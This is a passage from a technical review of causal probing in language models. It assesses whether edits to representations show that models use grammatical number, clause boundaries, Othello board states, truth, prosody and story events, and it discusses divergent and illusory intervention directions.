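Further tests, averaged over five runs, give a more favourable picture of the probe:

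| What was removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| 16 features chosen by weight and strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features with the largest probe weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the largest effect on the logits | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

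The second row uses only the probe and the activations, not the output. Those 16 features had almost as much effect as the whole direction. A ranking by weight alone fails because it ignores how strongly a feature fires. A feature with a weight of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with a weight of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. The 12% overlap therefore means that the probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter, not that the probe found the wrong direction.

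It is less clear whether the features with an effect encode truth. In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the features are causal. But the model had answered "True" 710 times, so far more answers could flip in that direction. The reported fall in accuracy, from 40.3% to 33.0%, implies that 74 of the 90 flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The edit therefore mainly affected true statements, as expected if the features encode truth. However, a general push away from "True" could have the same result if the model was less sure of its answers to true statements, which it had been instructed to answer deceptively with "False".

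The study covers one layer of one model. The researchers excluded a logistic-regression probe because its most important features depended on the weight penalty. Of all the features in its top 30 with a strong penalty or its top 30 with no penalty, only 7% were in both lists.

### Following the output instead of a probe

HDMI (hidden-state driven margin intervention) is the probe-free edit from *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. The researcher names a source word σ, such as "is", and a target word τ, such as "are". The edit then increases the margin between their logits:

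m(h) = logit(τ) − logit(σ)
h ← h + α∇m(h)

In the last layer, the gradient is the difference between two rows of the output matrix W, d = w_τ − w_σ, so it is the same at every step. After K steps, the edited vector is h + Kαd, and the margin has grown by Kα‖d‖². The experiments used 30 steps with α = 1.

In the first section's invented example, the [MASK] vector is (1, 1, 0.4), and its components encode the subject's number, an unused copy of that number and something unrelated. To favour "lock", HDMI moves the vector along d = (−3, 0, −0.5). A single step with α = 0.7 gives (−1.1, 1, 0.05) and lowers the logit difference between "locks" and "lock" from 3.2 to −3.3. This reverses the encoding of number that the output layer uses and leaves the unused copy unchanged. It also changes the unrelated third component, because the output depends on that too.

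On the agreement sentences from Wikipedia, HDMI had higher reliability than AlterRep in Llama-3-8B (0.87 against 0.77). The improvement came from selectivity, which rose from 0.65 to 0.81, while completeness was almost the same (0.94 and 0.95). When the researchers raised the target word's logit without also lowering the source word's, HDMI's completeness dropped to 0.74 and its reliability to 0.78.

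In one test on Llama-3-8B, HDMI was less reliable than the gradient-based method FGSM, with a reliability of 0.63 compared with 0.96. The test used sentences such as "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of".

### The problem of circularity

HDMI always changes the output, so the change isn't evidence that the model uses the named property. Suppose the [MASK] vector in the example had only its third component and contained no information about number. HDMI would still lower that component until "lock" became more probable than "locks", which would look like a successful switch to plural.

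The reliability scores avoid this problem because the edit doesn't use the validation probes. A completeness of 0.94 shows that editing along the direction taken from the output also changes the subject number that a separate probe predicts. In the last layer, however, the subject's number almost always matches the form of the next verb. The probe may be detecting the verb that the model is about to predict, in which case the two directions agree because both relate to the output.

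DAS has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its training also rewards any direction that leads to the desired answer. But one direction has to work for all pairs, including new ones, and the edit can copy only what distinguishes the source from the base. If two sentences differ only in the subject's number and their vectors are identical, DAS can't change anything. Success therefore shows that the representation distinguishes singular from plural subjects.

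A probe can show that too. But a large effect is not enough to show that the unedited model uses the difference, because DAS can create a link between the difference and the output. For example, DAS made the subject's number control the choice between "dog" and "give", although no rule of English links number to that choice. Arora and colleagues even found effects with DAS in a Pythia model with random initial weights, before it had learned any grammar. DAS may also work through a pathway that is inactive in the unedited model.

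DAS did less well on the carry in Gemma-2 2B, where it produced the predicted answer in only 31% of cases on average, even though it was trained to do so. A high score on a test this hard is more informative than a high score on a choice between two verbs.

The best way to avoid this circularity is to test predictions that the training did not reward. If a researcher trains DAS on "is" and "are", a direction that encodes number should also switch "walks" to "walk", while a direction that only makes "are" more likely might not. Similarly, copying one attribute from one city's representation to another's should leave the second city's other attributes unchanged. Multi-task DAS trains on this requirement, so its isolation score is not an independent test for the attributes used in training, and a fair test would include attributes left out of training.

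Probes have an advantage here because they are trained without the model's output. When an edit along a probe's direction changes the output as predicted, the direction was not trained to produce that change. The 31-fold change in the odds of a verb and the 18% of answers that flipped after the removal of the truth direction are evidence of this kind. If a probe's direction has no effect, DAS can help find one that the probe missed, provided the new direction passes a test on outputs it was not trained to produce.

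## What has causal probing found about the information models use?

English grammar often determines which word should change after an edit, so it was a natural first topic for causal probing. The most detailed early results, from 2021 and 2022, are about how BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects.

### Relative clauses and verb agreement

In sentences such as "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", Ravfogel and colleagues switched whether the [MASK] representation encodes a verb inside or outside the relative clause. They did this one layer at a time and measured how much probability BERT gave to the wrong choice between "is" and "are":

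P(error) = P(wrong form) / [P(wrong form) + P(right form)]

If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, an edit that makes [MASK] encode "inside the clause" should raise the error, because the verb would then have to agree with "officers". An edit towards "outside the clause" should lower it. Neither edit should affect the error if both nouns have the same number, or if the sentence has no relative clause.

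The error was 8% before any edit. Switching to "inside" raised it most in layer 7, by 14 percentage points. The opposite edit lowered it by at most 2 points, within the margin of error, but there was little error to correct. In sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb before the edit, the opposite edit lowered the error by up to 16 points. Neither edit had a significant effect on the control sentences. Edits in ten random subspaces of the same size caused very small changes that did not match any of the predictions.

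General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation. But even after the strongest edit, the error was only about 22%, so BERT still favoured the right verb. The edit may have been incomplete, or BERT may have other ways of finding the subject. A validation probe would have helped to tell these possibilities apart.

The researchers also learned the edit from one kind of relative clause ("that the employee welcomed") and applied it to others ("that was welcomed by the employee"). The effects went in the same direction but were smaller, which suggests that BERT's encoding is partly shared between kinds of clause. In BERT-large, the predicted effects appeared in layers 12 to 17 of 24, again in the middle. The smallest version, which has two layers, showed no such effect in either.

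### The route from noun to verb

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) traced how the subject's number reaches the verb. In "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", BERT must prefer "goes" to "go". They used INLP to remove number from either the subject noun or [MASK]. They trained one series of probes on nouns, one on visible verbs, one on masked verbs and one on a mixture.

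Probes could decode the number of nouns and visible verbs almost perfectly in every layer. The [MASK] representation acquires the information over the first seven layers. The removals gave a more detailed picture:

| Where the edit was made | Probes trained on | Effect on the choice of verb |
|---|---|---|
| Subject noun | Nouns | Harmful up to layer 8 |
| Subject noun | Visible or masked verbs | No harm |
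| Subject noun | Mixture | Harmful |
| [MASK] | Masked verbs | Harmful only after layer 9 |
| [MASK] | Nouns | No harm |
| [MASK] | Mixture | Little harm |

BERT therefore encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs. The probes trained on the mixture decoded number almost perfectly, yet removing their directions from [MASK] hardly affected BERT's choice. Applying one word class's edit to the other is also a useful control, because it deletes directions that do encode number somewhere in BERT. These edits did no harm, which suggests that the successful removals did not work merely by damaging the vector.

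A probe can decode grammatical number from [MASK] by the middle layers, but removing it there did not hurt performance. BERT may still use it, since later layers can copy it from the noun again. Removing it from [MASK] after layer 9 did hurt performance, presumably because little more number information arrives from other tokens.

Lasri and colleagues blocked attention over ranges of layers to find how information from the subject reaches [MASK]. Preventing [MASK] from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10%, and blocking layers 6 to 10 alone had nearly the same effect. Preventing all tokens from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by up to about 40%, with most of the drop coming from layers 2 to 8. So much of the information must pass through other words before it reaches [MASK].

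These layers fit well with the results on relative clauses, where changing the encoded clause boundary had the most effect in layers 5 to 8, while information about number was still moving to [MASK]. One explanation, which neither study tested directly, is that the boundary helps BERT choose which noun to take the number from, and that BERT has made this choice by layer 9.

### Grammatical number in later models

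Work since 2025 has confirmed that accurate probes can be poor guides to a model's behaviour. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested whether models preferred the grammatical version of difficult sentences over an ungrammatical one. It compared each result with whether a probe for the parse tree found the link between the two words that mattered. For most models, one succeeded and the other failed on roughly 40% to 60% of sentences, while a coin toss would disagree with the model on 50%. The paper did not edit the models' representations for this comparison, so the models may use a different encoding of the tree, or they may handle grammatical agreement without one.

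Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, edited the features of sparse autoencoders instead of using probes. They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities of singular and plural forms for 367 verbs. Using a single pair such as "is" and "are" could have been misleading, because an edit might affect the progressive tense ("is walking") instead of number.

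When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed plural features from a plural subject, Pythia-70M switched to singular verbs. Adding these features to a singular subject made it switch to plural verbs. Editing singular features worked less well. They conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. They found similar results in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

If they are right, removing number can be the same edit as switching it. Deleting the plural mark from "boys" would leave a noun that the model treats as singular, rather than one without number. A removal experiment would then change the verb after plural subjects but not after singular ones. Averaging over both would make the model seem to depend on number half as much as it does.

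Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a feature that influences verbs without taking part in the agreement they were studying. Increasing its value at the end of prompts such as "The dog that the woman sees" strongly favoured plural verbs. In unedited prompts, however, its value depended on the number of the noun inside the clause ("woman"), not that of the subject ("dog"), so the model could hardly be using it to make the next verb agree with "dog". They therefore required both that changing a feature affect the verb and that its values in unedited prompts clearly differ between singular and plural subjects.

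### Word meaning

Davies and colleagues tried to measure with one number whether a model relies on the right information in tasks about word meaning. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, they tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on 14 tasks, each covering one relation between words. For example, the "is a" task includes "A laser is a [MASK] which creates coherent light", where the answer is "device". Other tasks cover what something is part of, what it can do or what people use it for.

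In each task, one relation is relevant and the other 13 should not matter. The researchers trained a neural network probe for every relation and used FGSM with ε = 0.1 to make the last layer's [MASK] vector encode that the relation is absent. A model that relies only on the relevant relation should change its predictions after that edit and keep them after the others. Let O₁ be the share of the model's top predictions that stay the same after an edit to the relevant relation, and O₂ to O₁₄ the shares for the rest. The *competence score* is

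C = (1/14) × [(1 − O₁) + O₂ + … + O₁₄]

The final score is an average over all sentences and over the top k predictions, for each k from 1 to 10. A model that responds exactly as it should scores 1. A model whose predictions change completely after every edit scores 1/14, or 0.071.

| | Average accuracy | Average competence |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 31.0% | 0.381 |
| RoBERTa | 30.9% | 0.334 |
| Every edit changes everything | | 0.071 |

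Both models had competence scores above 0.071 on all 14 tasks, and BERT scored higher than RoBERTa on 12. RoBERTa scored higher on the other two, where it was also substantially more accurate. Across tasks, the difference in competence between the models had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the difference in accuracy (p = 0.064). Davies and colleagues suggest that partial competence may explain why small changes to a prompt can disrupt these models' performance.

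The baseline of 0.071 makes the scores look better than they are. Ineffective edits would make any model look highly competent, because if no edit changed any prediction, O₁ to O₁₄ would all be 1 and the score would be 13/14, or 0.93. The relevant relation also contributes only one of the 14 terms, so the score depends almost entirely on how little the other 13 edits change the predictions.

BERT's score of 0.381 is the average of the formula's 14 terms, so the terms add up to 14 × 0.381 = 5.33. The first term lies between 0 and 1, so the other 13 add up to between 4.33 and 5.33, an average of 0.33 to 0.41. Edits to supposedly irrelevant relations therefore replaced about 59% to 67% of BERT's top predictions. The same calculation gives 64% to 72% for RoBERTa.

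These changes could mean that both models rely heavily on the wrong relations. They could also mean that the edits damaged much more than their targets, a problem Canby and colleagues later found with FGSM in BERT's last layer. Some relations also overlap. For example, knowing what a tree is made of helps to determine what kind of thing it is. RoBERTa's lower score may partly reflect greater sensitivity to edits of this size. The measure would be easier to interpret if O₁ were reported separately from the average of the others, next to the effect of random edits.

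### Board positions in Othello

Board games avoid some of these difficulties because the rules determine the correct output for any position. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a small transformer, with eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers, trained on lists of legal moves in Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a move turns over any opposing discs enclosed between two of the player's own. The training data contained only moves such as "A4", without the board or the rules. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones, so the model learned which moves are legal rather than which are good.

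The 2022 study trained neural network probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. It then used a probe's gradient to edit the model's representation of one square and had the model predict the next move. Changing a disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, so the edit's expected effect is precise. The model's predictions largely matched the legal moves on the edited board, even when no legal game could have led to that position. Those impossible positions are especially informative because the model cannot have memorised the moves that follow them.

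Linear probes had done much worse at decoding the colours, which suggested that the model encodes the board nonlinearly. The 2023 study found that linear probes work well if they predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. Editing the model's representations along the directions these probes learned also changed the predicted moves as intended.

A simple calculation shows why the labels matter. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1:

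| Owner of the disc, m | Player to move, t | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mine) | 1 (black) | black |
| −1 (yours) | 1 (black) | white |
| 1 (mine) | −1 (white) | white |
| −1 (yours) | −1 (white) | black |

If a representation encodes m and t as two components, a linear probe can read m from the first one. It can't read the colour, because that depends on whether m and t have the same sign (black) or different signs (white), as in the earlier example where LEACE had nothing to remove. A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose an unsuitable description of the property.

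*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, trained on Othello moves. It reports up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision, and finds that the models learned similar board features. The original result is therefore less likely to be an accident of one small network. However, recovering the layout shows only that it is decodable, and the evidence that models use it still comes from editing their representations.

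### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for directions in Llama models that separate true statements from false ones. They used simple statements about subjects such as cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. Each prompt listed several statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and ended with one for the model to label. They took the difference between the mean representations of true and false statements, and added it to the representation of a false statement or subtracted it from that of a true one.

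They measured the effect on a scale set by the model's normal behaviour. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For an edit meant to make a false statement look true, the effect is

(D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treats false statements as it normally treats true ones. If D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, an edit that raises D for false statements to 0.1 has an effect of 0.5.

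Directions from class means had larger effects than directions from logistic regression, although both separated true from false statements about equally well. Directions learned from one subject could also change the model's answers about another. This transfer is the study's best evidence that the directions encode truth, because a direction that only encoded facts about cities should not affect judgements about Spanish words. The direction may instead encode something close to truth, such as whether people commonly assert a statement. In the later experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing a truth probe's direction from Gemma-2-9B flipped 18% of answers, so that model's judgements did not depend on this direction alone.

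### Tone of voice

Two studies from August 2026 examine models that take speech as input. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested whether four such models use prosody (the melody, timing and loudness of speech). Prosody can turn a statement into a question or make the same sentence sound happy or sad. The recordings paired the same or nearly the same words with different prosody, so a transcript would not reveal the answer.

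To see how much the models use prosody, the researchers gave them either a transcript, the recording, or a transcript with a written note about how the speaker sounded. They also checked whether the models' internal states contained the right answer. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the output matrix to representations from earlier layers, at the answer position and looked for the layer that best separated the two answers.

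In seven of eleven combinations of model and task, the answer was decodable, but the recording helped less than the written note. In telling questions from statements, for example, three models gained only 30% to 36% as much from the recording as from the note. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, classified every recording as a statement, although a linear probe could separate its representations of questions and statements perfectly. The written note may be an unfairly high standard, since a model may rely more on text than on sound.

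Peng and Nuchged then added a multiple, α, of the difference between class means to the representation at the answer position. They measured the *injection slope*, which is how much the log-odds of the expected answer rise for each unit of α. All 18 slopes were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 3.20. For neutral and angry speech in Qwen2.5-Omni, the slope was 2.01, so adding the difference once (α = 1) multiplied the odds of "angry" by about 7.5. The share of angry recordings that the model labelled "angry" rose from 36.6% without the edit to 100% at α = 2.

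The edit pushes every recording towards "angry", which makes that improvement less impressive. Suppose the log-odds of "angry" are 1, −1 and −2 for three angry recordings and −3, −4 and −5 for three neutral ones. The model labels only the first recording "angry". Adding 2.5 to all six values makes every answer correct, and adding 6 makes the model label all the recordings "angry". The edit only moves the threshold and adds no information about individual recordings. Peng and Nuchged likewise describe the effect as a bias in one direction, and found that the model's answer also changed for some recordings from the other class.

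As a check, they replaced the representation at the answer position with one from a real recording of the opposite class. Unlike the artificial shift, this inserts a vector the model itself produced. On one collection of emotional speech, all 16 average changes in log-odds went in the expected direction, and swaps in opposite directions had effects of similar size. The changes were 3.3 to 5.2 for Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, and at most 0.6 for Phi-4-multimodal.

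Because the copied states occur naturally, the effect is unlikely to depend on an unusual vector. But as with the swaps by Han and colleagues, a late representation at the answer position also contains the answer the model was about to give, so copying it would probably change the output whatever that answer was based on. The smallest injection slope was for DeSTA2.5-Audio on questions and statements, where decoding was perfect, so information can evidently be encoded clearly without strongly influencing the answer.

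### Emotion outside the answer readout

In the second study, *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) examined where such information gets lost. Five models classified recordings from two collections as happy, sad, angry or neutral. The researchers compared each model's answers with those of two linear classifiers, which they tested on speakers absent from the classifiers' training data. One classifier received only the relative logits of the four answers, and the other received the full representation behind them.

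| | Model's answer | Classifier on the four logits | Classifier on the full representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D collection | 90.6% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D collection | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Phi-4-multimodal, CREMA-D collection | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |
| Average of all ten combinations | 47.4% | 57.1% | 75.2% |

On average, about a third of the 27.8-point gap lies between the logits and the answer. Some of this loss comes from a general bias toward certain answers. Peng and Nuchged estimated this bias from unlabelled recordings and subtracted it from the logits, which improved accuracy in all ten combinations, by 1.0 to 13.9 points. Moving the threshold can therefore improve accuracy without adding information about emotion, as in the example with angry recordings.

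The other two thirds lie between the full representation and the four logits. Only the differences between the four answers' rows in the output matrix affect which answer wins, and four rows have three independent differences. In the last layer, changes to the representation at right angles to all three differences cannot alter the ranking of the answers. Such changes in earlier layers can still alter it, because later layers may move the information into the directions of those differences.

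The researchers therefore edited an earlier layer. They took two recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions, and copied a four-dimensional part of one recording's representation into the other's. This part came from the directions of the four output rows, from directions outside them selected with a probe for decoding emotion, or from random directions outside them.

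Three of the probe's directions were enough to decode emotion in new speakers with 48.1% to 94.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. But copying the probe's four directions changed at most 2.1 percentage points more answers than copying random directions did. Copying the directions of the output rows changed 1.8 to 36.3 points more than random, which is partly to be expected because those directions come from the output layer. The probe result is more informative because it shows that a probe can find directions that encode emotion well but hardly affect the answer.

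In Qwen2-Audio, copying the probe's directions at layer 20 did shift the logits towards the other recording's emotion, but only by 0.19, which was usually too little to change the top answer. At that layer, the edit changed answers to the other emotion about as often as copying the output directions did. Four directions may also be too few if a model spreads emotion over many.

### Coming events in stories

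A model's representations may contain hints about events it has not yet written, which offers another way to test whether the model uses information. Jung and colleagues had four models write 500 stories each and used another language model to mark 23,355 important events. The labels recorded whether an event changed a character's inner life, relations between characters, or the outside world. At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of later events.

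Probes could decode the types of events at least four events ahead in all four models. But the text already written contains clues about later events, as a story about a quarrel is likely to continue with more changes in relationships. The researchers therefore compared the probes with classifiers that received numerical summaries of the same text from a separate model. The probes did significantly better than the classifiers using both main kinds of summary only for the next event. Decoding more distant events is therefore weak evidence of planning, because it may reflect what the story so far makes likely.

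In a steering experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B, adding the probe's direction at the second-highest strength raised the share of social events by 17.1 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4. At the highest strength, adding it raised the share by 26.1 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 32.7. The edits also changed the shares of the other event types.

Gemma-4-31B responded differently in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. Pushing in either direction at high strength reduced the share of social events, and the text often broke down. Yet its future events were the easiest to decode of all four models, with an average precision of 0.754 for the next event, compared with 0.701 for OLMo. Gemma may still use the information, since the layer or strength may have been wrong for it. The success with OLMo doesn't show that the unedited model uses this direction to prepare the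 next event, because editing every token may simply make the model more likely to write about relationships.

### Sorting the findings

| Information | Assessment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nouns and masked verbs in BERT | Decodable and used | Removal harms agreement only with the right word class and in the expected layers |
| Relative clause boundaries, middle layers of BERT | Decodable and used | Errors change in both predicted directions, and control sentences stay the same |
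| Othello board positions | Decodable and used | Predicted moves follow the rules for the edited board |
| Truth of simple statements in Llama | Decodable and probably used | Edits transfer between subjects, but the direction may encode something close to truth |
| Relative clause boundaries, other layers of BERT | Decodable with little effect | Edits do not shift agreement as grammar predicts |
| Emotion outside the answer readout | Decodable with little effect | Copying it changes few answers, though some reaches the logits |
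| Relations between words in BERT and RoBERTa | Unclear | Edits to irrelevant relations changed most predictions |
| Prosody at the answer position | Unclear | The edits shift answers, but may work mainly as a bias or by copying an answer |
| Future events in stories | Unclear | Steering worked in one of two models and affected the whole story |

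## Does an edited representation still go through the model's normal computation?

Several findings in the last section rely on an edit that changed a model's answer as predicted. This is evidence of how the model normally works only if later layers process the edited vector as they would a real one. But an edit can produce a vector that the model never forms on real text. Later layers may then produce the expected answer through computation that no real text triggers. A validation probe can't rule this out, because it checks only what the edited vector encodes.

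### How an edit leaves the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a circle to show how easily an edit can produce a representation outside the region where the model's own representations lie. Suppose that all of a model's representations of one class lie on or inside a circle of radius r centred at the origin, and that two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r). This point is √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r from the centre, so it lies outside the circle even though both coordinates come from real representations.

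They prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, where any value of one coordinate can occur with any values of the others. DAS copies along a learned direction, which is the same operation with rotated axes.

Grant and colleagues also measured this divergence in models of the Llama family. They used the *earth mover's distance*, which is the smallest average distance the edited vectors would have to move to match the distribution of the natural ones. They tested mean-difference edits and sparse autoencoders in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a version of DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model. In all three cases, the edited vectors were further from the natural ones than natural vectors were from each other. The autoencoder only reconstructed representations, without changing any features, so reconstruction alone can move vectors outside the natural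 range.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence doesn't matter if it doesn't affect later computation. If the next step multiplies h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. The vectors v for which this holds form the *null space* of W. In the three-component example from the first section, the logit difference was three times the first component plus half the third. Changing the second component from 1 to 50 would create a vector unlike any real one, but the logit difference would stay at 3.2.

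Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless, but add that whether it is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that does not affect the output of a block of layers may still alter what one layer inside the block computes.

Divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an edit. Their example is a small network with three hidden units:

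unit 1 = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
unit 2 = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural vectors, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the B vectors should change their class to A.

| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
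|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Mean of the A vectors: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural vector. The second works through unit 1, which natural A vectors also activate, but it needs a positive x₄ to activate that unit, and in natural vectors x₄ is positive only for B. A check for newly active units would therefore detect only the first edit.

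A hidden pathway may also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which wins if a signal from the context is strong enough. For the natural vectors, the signal must exceed 1.25. After the first edit, unit 3 already contributes towards C, so the signal only has to exceed 0.75. Tests with a signal below 0.75 would show only the expected answer, A.

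### Keeping edits close to real representations

Grant and colleagues reduce divergence with an extra loss term, the *counterfactual latent loss*. For each edit, they take real representations of inputs that already have the values the edit should produce, and average them into a target t. They then train DAS on

DAS loss + ε [½‖h′ − t‖² − ½ cos(h′, t)]

where h′ is the edited vector and ε sets the weight of the new term. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε brought the edited vectors closer to natural ones without making the edits less successful. In an artificial task with ten classes, they used a modified version of the new loss in place of the DAS loss, applying it only to the directions that carry the two relevant properties. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and more than 99% of edits succeeded with either loss. Directions trained with the new loss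 also transferred better to classes that were absent from training.

The method reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and a small remaining divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. It also requires real examples with the right combination of values. Such examples were so rare in the Llama data that the researchers had to generate more.

An average of real vectors can also be unnatural. In the table above, the network outputs B for the mean of the A vectors. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* mentions a similar problem with word vectors: feeding a model their probability-weighted average quickly ruins the fluency of its text, even without an edit.

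Another approach is to move the representation along a curve instead of a straight line. If natural representations lie on the circle itself, a straight path from (r, 0) to (0, r) leaves the circle and is only 0.71r from the centre at its midpoint, while a path along the circle stays on it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares the two kinds of path for editing a model's estimate of a distribution's mean. Straight edits led to next-token predictions that did not fit the target distribution, while edits along a fitted curve led to predictions closer to it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses the same idea. Both methods require a researcher to find the curve first, which is easier for a quantity such as a mean than for a property with two values.

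### An effect assembled from two unrelated directions

Hidden pathways are a particular concern for methods that search for a direction with a large effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a search can go wrong. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden components:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

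The first component varies with the input but is *disconnected*, meaning that the output does not depend on it. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Copied from the source | Edited hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
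| First component | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second component | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third component | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Value along (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last edit combines two components that have no effect when copied separately. It takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected component and moves half of that difference into the dormant component. The output is the same as if the third component had been copied, although the edit does not change that component.

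Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had found that attention passes on the position of the repeated name and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained DAS on the 3,072 activations inside this MLP. Its output has only 768 components, so at least 2,304 dimensions of these activations are disconnected. For comparison, they trained DAS on the representation after layer 8 (the running sum).

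The table shows how much each edit reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. At a 100% reduction the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the repeated name tends to have the higher logit.

| What was copied | Reduction, MLP activations | Answers flipped | Reduction, running sum | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
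| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, although that part had no effect alone. Copying all the MLP activations even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the running sum, the connected part was nearly as effective as the whole direction. No direction in the running sum is disconnected from all later layers, so "connected" here means that the three attention heads most involved in this task can read it.

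The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that sends information and one that receives it. They therefore recommend searching in the running sum, through which all information at a token must pass.

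### The reply

The group that developed DAS disputes this interpretation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that natural activations usually vary in disconnected directions too, so a direction can have a disconnected part and still be the one the network uses. In the small network, even the third component has one:

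(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. An edit with only the second part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the correct direction would also count as an illusion.

However, this calculation leaves the second part at a length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' test rescales it to length 1, because it copies the value along the whole line through that part, and the output is then 5 again. The same happens with the misleading direction, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. We therefore can't use this small network to tell whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

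Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to count as a finding. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, while DAS reached about 85% in their own work on another model. They add that a 50% reduction in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. In GPT-2, though, the logit difference was about 3.5 before the edit, so the 46.7% reduction is not trivial, as it lowers the odds of the right name by a factor of about five. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

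Wu and colleagues' reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. There, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just produce the other fact's answer and would probably fail on new facts.

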